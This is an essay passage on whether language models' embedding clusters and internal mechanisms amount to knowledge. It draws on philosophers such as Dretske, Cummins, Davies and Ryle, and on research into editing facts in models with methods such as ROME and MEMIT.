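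Text differs from video in more than its symbols, which weakens the comparison. Text also records people's arguments, explanations and corrections, and a model might learn to reason from these examples rather than from the medium's compact form. Rothschild's reading is also compatible with the previous one, because training on sentences favors vectors that track who did what to whom, since the next word often depends on it.

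The clusters play a different role under each of the three readings. If symbols are absent, the model has only structures like its cluster of animal words. If symbols belong to the language, the cluster is part of how the model gets from one written symbol to the next, and "a cat is an animal" is fully symbolic only when it appears in the text. If vectors realise symbols, the clusters are groups of fillers. Binding doesn't need such groups, since it appeared in the networks that reversed lists of letters, where the task made no letter more like another, and in lists of unrelated nouns such as "lion, trouble, kindness".

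Clusters could still make binding more useful. The tensor product multiplies a filler by a role, so similar fillers in the same role give similar results. What a model has learned about "the dog chased the cat" can therefore carry over to "the wolf chased the cat", whereas two arbitrary symbols would have nothing in common unless a rule connected them. But even good clusters don't supply the roles. The static vectors for "cat" and "animal" can fill the two places in is-a(cat, animal), but if a model distinguishes those places, its layers must do so when they process the words in a sentence, as the larger Gemma's layers did in the swap experiments.

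## Whether the clusters amount to knowledge

A cluster lacks the relation in is-a(cat, animal), which a symbolic system stores, but it could still be knowledge by a weaker standard. Philosophers have described several, from carrying information up to justified true belief. Two useful statements for testing these standards are "a cat is an animal", which is true of every cat, and "doctors work in hospitals", which is a generalisation because many doctors work elsewhere.

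### Information and conformity

The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, although the tree knows nothing. In 1981 the American philosopher Fred Dretske gave a strict definition of carrying information, under which a signal carries the information that something is the case only if the probability that it is the case, given the signal, is 1. Cummins (1986) notes in *Inexplicit Information* that, in this usage, a system can't have the information that something is so when it isn't.

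Few clusters are that reliable. Suppose that 10 percent of the words in a vocabulary name animals, but 90 percent of the words in one cluster do. Learning that a word is in the cluster raises the probability that it names an animal from 0.1 to 0.9, which is good evidence but not information in Dretske's sense. Cummins uses a looser sense, in which information can be false, and in that sense the clusters carry a great deal of information. The position of "cat" indicates that the word names an animal, and the position of "doctor" indicates some connection with hospitals, though a high cosine similarity doesn't distinguish working in a hospital from inspecting one.

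Conforming to a rule requires more, namely that a system's outputs match the ones the rule would give. Even this establishes little. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its outputs might match the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, and equally the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule fits, but that rule would still only describe the network's behaviour. The daxable corgis raised the same difficulty, because membership and similarity gave the same answer until the questions were about penguins and bees.

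A language model can conform to "a cat is an animal" in this sense, but its static clusters can't, because they have no outputs until the layers process them.

### A chess program and its queen

A description of a program can be useful even if it matches nothing written in the program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark predicted the rival's play, since an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet no line of the rival's code amounted to a statement that the queen should come out early. In Dennett's theory, roughly, a system believes something if treating the system as a rational agent with that belief reliably predicts what it does. On this view, a language model that gives sensible answers to questions about cats believes that cats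 are animals, whatever its vectors look like.

Cummins agreed that such descriptions are useful, but asked what in the system makes them apt. A chess program's tendency to bring its queen out too soon might come from the order of its steps. If it considers its least valuable pieces first, moves on only when it finds no good move, and favours aggressive moves, which are rare early in a game, it will reach the queen too soon. Or the tendency might depend on the opponents. The program might use poor tactics to control the centre, which good players exploit until only the queen can protect the knights. Cummins compared this to directions such as "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon", which lead to a house without stating its location and work only in the right streets.

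According to Cummins, even a chess program with an explicit instruction to bring its queen out early does not believe that it should. It carries out the instruction much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it stores them and consults them when choosing a move. Cummins concludes that a system knows or believes something only if it represents it, can use that representation as a premise in reasoning, and can assess it against evidence.

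A cluster resembles the directions to the house. The closeness of "cat" to "animal" leads to correct answers only with particular layers and prompts, and with others a similar closeness leads from koalas to eucalyptus. Someone who had noticed this leakage could predict some of GPT-4o's answers by assuming it believes that people eat what their favourite animals eat. The predictions would succeed because of word associations, without any such belief. Predictive success is therefore too weak a test of what a cluster contributes. But Cummins's conditions may be too strict, since they exclude anything that guides a system but that the system cannot examine.

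### Davies's three conditions

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies described a standard between these two. By this standard, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not explicit anywhere in the system but a single internal cause produces all the behaviour the rule describes. Budding explains Davies's three conditions with a small network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin".

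The condition of semantic description requires that the network's inputs and outputs stand for something. The input "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" is about a landmark, and the output "Paris" names a city. We can therefore say that differently worded inputs depend on the same fact.

Causal systematicity requires the inside of the network to match that pattern. Every input about the Eiffel Tower must lead to "Paris" through the same mechanism, which Davies calls "a causal common factor". A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers without meeting this condition. Researchers can tell the two kinds of network apart by intervening on them, because changing a common mechanism changes all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorised sentence changes only one answer.

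This condition also answers an objection that W.V. Quine raised against Noam Chomsky's theory that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. Many sets of rules fit the same behaviour, and Quine asked how anyone could tell which set guides it. On Davies's account, which set guides the behaviour depends on the mechanism that produces it.

The last condition, syntactic structure, concerns what triggers the right mechanism. "Syntactic" here refers to physical properties of the input, not grammar. All inputs about the Eiffel Tower must share some property that causes the network to process them in the same way, such as one unit that is active for all of them and no others.

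Davies argued that networks with distributed representations do not meet this condition. In such a network, "coffee" produces one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles them all, and tacit knowledge requires a common mechanism.

### Nearness in place of a shared property

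Budding replies that the patterns needn't share an identical property. A language model's embedding layer places inputs with similar meanings close together, and Budding argues that this closeness is enough for the model to recognise the inputs as similar and process them through a shared mechanism. If Budding is right, the clusters supply what Davies thought was missing.

For a single word, Davies's original condition may be enough, because the token "coffee" has the same static embedding in both phrases. Budding needs nearness for inputs that mean nearly the same thing but share no token, such as "cat" and "feline", and for different members of a class, such as "cat" and "trout".

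But closeness doesn't carry over from one pair to the next as a shared property does. If A and B share a property, and B and C share it too, then A and C share it. Among the four invented vectors, each step from "cat" to "animal" to "hospital" to "doctor" has a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, but "cat" and "doctor" have a similarity of only 0.38. If a similarity of 0.80 were enough for two inputs to use the same mechanism, all four words would use it. Closeness also doesn't determine how the model processes the inputs. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.98 can still lead to opposite predictions, as in the invented example of "bank".

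A better candidate is the component that Park and colleagues found in the vectors for all of Gemma's animal words. Gemma also uses these vectors to represent its input tokens, so a layer could detect animal words with one weighted sum and a cut-off, even though the vectors for "cat" and "trout" differ in other ways. The component would then come close to the shared property that Davies required. However, the geometry shows only that a layer could perform this test, not that any layer does.

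"Doctor" and "hospital" are a harder case for Budding. If their closeness sends them through the same mechanism, a model should treat hospitals as it treats doctors, and might infer that a hospital went to medical school. To know that doctors work in hospitals, a model needs a mechanism that leads from one to the other while keeping them distinct. Budding could answer that closeness matters only between inputs about the same fact. But the embedding layer mixes that kind of closeness with closeness in theme, so later layers have to separate them.

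### Editing a fact

Budding's evidence for common mechanisms comes from later layers. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to locate individual facts in language models and change them. They located facts by a method called causal tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which falls to 0.001 when random noise is added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The researchers then copy internal vectors from the original run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measure how much the probability recovers. On average, it recovered most in fairly early layers.

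To change a fact, Meng and colleagues treated a table of weights W in one of these layers as a memory. It receives a vector k, the key, at the last token of the subject and produces a vector Wk, the value, which contributes to the answer. The simplest way to replace this value with a new one, v*, is:

W′ = W + (v* - Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

The new table maps k to exactly v*, but it also changes the values for other keys, in proportion to their dot product with k. If the invented vectors were keys, an edit to "cat" (5, 1) would change the value for "animal" 85 percent (22/26) as much as the value for "cat", and the value for "doctor" 38 percent as much. The actual method, ROME, uses statistics about many other subjects to limit these side effects.

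Budding reports that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Edits usually also changed the answers to paraphrased questions, and mostly left unrelated answers unchanged. Budding regards this as preliminary evidence that the edited parts act as causal common factors.

It is weak evidence about nearness, though. In the measure Hase and colleagues describe, paraphrases always keep the exact wording of the subject, so "Eiffel Tower" has the same tokens in each one. The tests also reward an edit for not spreading to similar subjects, so an edit that moves Paris out of France should leave Marseille there. Clustering makes this harder, because subjects with similar keys are harder to change separately.

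Hase and colleagues also questioned whether successful edits reveal where facts are stored. They took 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, edited each at several layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that layer. Edits at layer 6, the usual choice, achieved on average 99 percent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. The average was above 96 percent at every other layer they tested except the last. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 percent.

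When edits succeed almost everywhere, their success varies too little for tracing to explain much. This is also a problem for Budding's argument. If an edit works just as well where tracing finds little sign of a fact, its success doesn't show that the edited weights had stored the fact. The edit may instead create a new route to the answer that overrides the old one. Budding acknowledges the result and suggests that common factors may extend over several layers. These edits don't establish that, though it may be true.

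### Moving a cobra among the dogs

A closer test of "a cat is an animal" changes the class of a thing and checks whether its properties follow. If a cobra were a dog, it should bark and play fetch. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, made 976 changes of this kind to Llama 2 7B, involving animals, plants, foods, drinks, instruments and vehicles. They used ROME, ordinary further training, and a prompt that began "Imagine that". Nineteen people answered the same kind of multiple-choice questions. Guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time. These are the percentages of correct answers:

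| | New class | Properties that should change | Properties that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 3 | 14 | 78 |
| Further training | 98 | 23 | 73 |
| ROME | 78 | 43 | 76 |
| Prompt | 100 | 47 | 91 |
| People | not tested | 86 | 91 |

With ROME, some properties changed to match the new class although the edit never mentioned them, which wouldn't happen if the model had memorised each fact separately. But if one mechanism connected a class with all its properties, many more should have changed. The editing method isn't the only reason they didn't, since telling the model about the new class in the prompt worked only slightly better. Llama 2 7B is a small, old model, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

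Results for changes to a concept itself are mixed. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023) introduces a method called REMEDI and describes using it to add a feature to a concept, such as being used for chopping wood. Related features also became more probable, while unrelated ones hardly changed. This supports Budding's view that facts about a concept share some of their processing, although association alone could also explain the change in related features.

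Other researchers edited the definitions of concepts in language models. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this task using the example of "publisher", whose instances include Victoria University Press. If the definition changes, the model may also have to treat the instances differently. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found that models mostly still recognised the old instances as members after an edit to a concept's definition. In these models, the definition and the membership of a class seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms.

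The most serious doubts about editing come from tests with negated prompts. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods on four collections of facts. In one example, they edited models to answer that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux was English, then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". After editing with a method called MEMIT, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 98 percent of the ordinary prompts in one collection and to 69 percent of the negated ones. Even when the edit used a negated sentence, such as one ending "is not English", the model gave the negated answer, in this case "English", to the ordinary prompt 82 percent of the time.

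Liu and colleagues conclude that such edits create a shortcut from the name to the answer, so the words between them have little effect. But in another collection, the same method produced the new answer for 78 percent of ordinary prompts and only 6 percent of negated ones. Unedited language models can also mishandle negation, so the best comparison would be with facts the model learned in training.

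True-or-false questions avoid this difficulty. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B produced the new answer to 93 percent of the prompts in the first collection, but classified the corresponding statement correctly only 37 percent of the time. A person who knew the new fact would do both. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an edited model produces the new fact, then contradicts it and does not return to it.

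A model can reject an edit without lacking knowledge. *CRANE* (2026) describes models that accept images and write out their reasoning. When researchers put a false fact in the prompt and added a picture that contradicted it, the models typically wrote reasoning that described the picture, noted the conflict and favored the picture. This is a failed edit, but it is closer to success by Cummins's standard because the model appears to assess a claim against evidence.

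Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments on property inheritance are better evidence of tacit knowledge of classes than fact editing is. Swapping one part of the vectors changed the answers about many classes, as Davies's common factor should. However, that part was in the model's layers and also encoded similarity, so it matched the rule only approximately.

### Knowing how

In the 1940s, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle popularized the distinction between "knowing how" and "knowing that." He denied that skill consists in consulting statements. If every intelligent act required a person to consider a rule first, then considering the right rule, which can itself be done well or badly, would require another rule, and so on without end. On this view, a person can know how to use "cat" without having a definition in mind, and a model's lack of an explicit rule doesn't show that it lacks this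 kind of knowledge.

Cummins uses appliance repair to illustrate how skill and belief can be separate. A novice may believe that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and infer that the plug needs checking. An expert just checks the plug. Cummins would call this knowledge only if the expert's rule is represented in memory, whereas Ryle would judge it by how the expert performs.

But Ryle didn't count every reliable performance as a skill. A clock keeps good time without any intelligence, because it doesn't adapt to new circumstances or notice mistakes as a skilled person does. Language models adapt to some extent. For example, two of them responded differently to "all bears" and "some bears". The static vectors are the same in every prompt, so they can't be a skill by themselves, though they can contribute to one.

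Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, goes further, arguing that language models work only with practices and have no representations that could be true or false. (ZPD stands for "zone of proximal development", a term from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children learn to think abstractly through interaction with adults.) Wallis discusses a model that plays good chess by continuing written records such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6". On this account, the tokens stand for moves in a performance, and the model doesn't need to represent the pieces. Wallis argues that the tokens "Nf3" and "Nc6" alone can't show that they refer to the same knight.

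In that opening they in fact refer to different knights, one White's and the other Black's, as a reader can tell from the order of the moves. A sequence of moves therefore contains information about the pieces, and a model could use it to keep track of the board. Budding cites a 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues that found evidence that a model trained on Othello moves does this. Good play alone is consistent with both Wallis's explanation and one that involves representations, but this kind of evidence from inside the model favours representations.

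In Wallis's best example, a researcher showed an illiterate peasant a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which of them one word could cover. The peasant put the log with the tools. When told that the other three were tools, he replied that people with tools still need wood to build anything. This is a thematic grouping, like "doctor" with "hospital". He plainly knew what all four things were for, so grouping things thematically is not a sign of ignorance. But he could also give a reason for his grouping and defend it against another one, which a cluster can't do.

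### Belief and justification

The traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief. Both test statements are true, if the one about doctors allows for exceptions. The belief condition is more difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes a view on which believing that whales are mammals means standing in the right psychological relation to an inner sentence, with one part for whales and another for mammals. A cluster can't be such a sentence, because closeness is symmetric and can't distinguish "whales are mammals" from "mammals are whales." The combinations of words and roles that McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-OSS are more like such sentences, but a model can represent a sentence without believing it, since it also has to represent the sentences it rejects.

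Budding doesn't claim that tacit knowledge is belief. Beliefs can contribute to many kinds of reasoning and action, while tacit knowledge typically operates only in particular tasks, such as forming sentences. People are also often unaware of their tacit knowledge, and a speaker may follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts needed to state it. For this reason, some philosophers doubt that "knowledge" is the right word for it.

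Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Some hold that a reliable process is enough. Nearly everything people write about cats is consistent with their being animals, so learning from text is reliable on this point, and many people learn that whales are mammals in the same way. But training rewards agreement with the text, so its reliability about the world depends on how accurate the writers are. A widespread misconception would shape the vectors just as a widely known fact does. Other philosophers require a believer to be able to give reasons. A model can write reasons for thinking that a cat is an animal, but its layers produce them, and the cluster doesn't contain them.

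### Whether text alone can give words a meaning

All of this assumes that "cat" in a model is about cats, which Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) calls into question. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary, where every definition consists of more unfamiliar characters. Symbols defined only by other symbols aren't connected to anything in the world, so Harnad proposed linking some of them to categories learned through the senses.

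Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to take one person's place. When the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never encountered bears or sticks. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what people use them to communicate about, and conclude that a model can't learn it from text alone.

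Current models give sensible advice about unfamiliar emergencies, so the failure in the story is a poor prediction of how they behave. Bender and Koller could still keep their conclusion about meaning by saying that a system with enough text successfully imitates understanding. The dispute is then about whether meaning requires a connection to things at all.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that meaning doesn't always require reference to things in the world. On their view, much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, or how its concept relates to others. "Unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns, and a person can use "quark" competently without having observed one. If a model connects "cat" with "animal", "fur" and "vet" in the way people do, it has captured at least part of the word's meaning.

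Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) make a related but more limited claim in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*. They argue that language models show that distribution is enough for reasonably human-like use of language, especially for inferential competence, the ability to connect words with other words. They accept that a model receives only sequences of symbols. ChatGPT can't see the letter "c", for example, but it can use a description of it as an oval with a piece missing on the right. The description isn't the same as seeing the letter, but they see no obvious limit on how good the approximation could become.

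Conceptual role is hard to apply to the clusters because closeness doesn't distinguish the relation between "cat" and "animal" from the relation between "doctor" and "hospital". Differences between vectors, word order, and the computations in the layers all provide relations that closeness leaves out. A defender of conceptual role should therefore locate a word's meaning in the whole model, not just the clusters.

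Another reply relies on the history of the text. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell the difference. Words in training text likewise come from people who have dealt with cats and hospitals. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that this causal connection can help ground a model's internal states but isn't enough by itself. A photocopier also reproduces words with a suitable history, and nobody thinks its parts represent cats. On their account, the states must also have acquired the function of carrying information about the world.

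### By-products and functions

Dretske's later work and that of Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, explain representation through functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Pumping is its function because pumping helped earlier animals survive and is why animals still have hearts, whereas the sound is a by-product. A heart therefore malfunctions if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps silently. On this view, an internal state can likewise misrepresent the world only if it has the function of indicating something or of guiding a system that depends on it. Dretske held that learning can create such functions when a state comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates.

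If the taxonomy in the vectors is only a by-product of co-occurrence, as Nava and Wyart suggest, it may have no function, like the sound of the heart. But by-products can acquire functions. If a later layer began to use the component common to animal words to predict which properties a new animal will have, and this improved the predictions, training would preserve the component partly because of that use. Researchers could look for this by removing the component at different stages of training and measuring how much worse the model becomes at extending properties from animals to cats. If removing it did more damage later in training, that would suggest that the layers had come to depend on it.

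Even then, it would be unclear whether the component represents animals or only contexts in which people write animal words. Philosophers have long debated a similar case, in which a frog snaps at flies but also at small dark pellets. On Millikan's account, the frog's internal state represents food, because its feeding system does its job only when the frog catches food. The corresponding job of a model's layers during ordinary training is to predict the next token, and their success depends on what people write and only indirectly on animals.

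*Does the Eye Know Calculus?* distinguishes representations that aim at true belief from rules or instructions that help a system reach a useful state. A cluster that exists only because it improves prediction is more like an instruction to treat certain tokens alike, so it can be useless but not false.

Mollo and Millière argue that later training can make a model's success depend on facts about the world. When people rate a model's answers, a suggestion to serve playdough for lunch should get a low score because playdough isn't food, however often the word occurs in sentences about eating. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that such training makes much difference to meaning. Schüle argues that it mainly controls the output without significantly altering the internal representation, and that earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities without it.

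This doesn't settle the question, because a state's function depends on why it persists as well as on its form. Training on ratings could leave a component unchanged while adding a new reason for it to persist. But if Schüle is right about the representations, such training will also tend to leave "playdough" among the foods.
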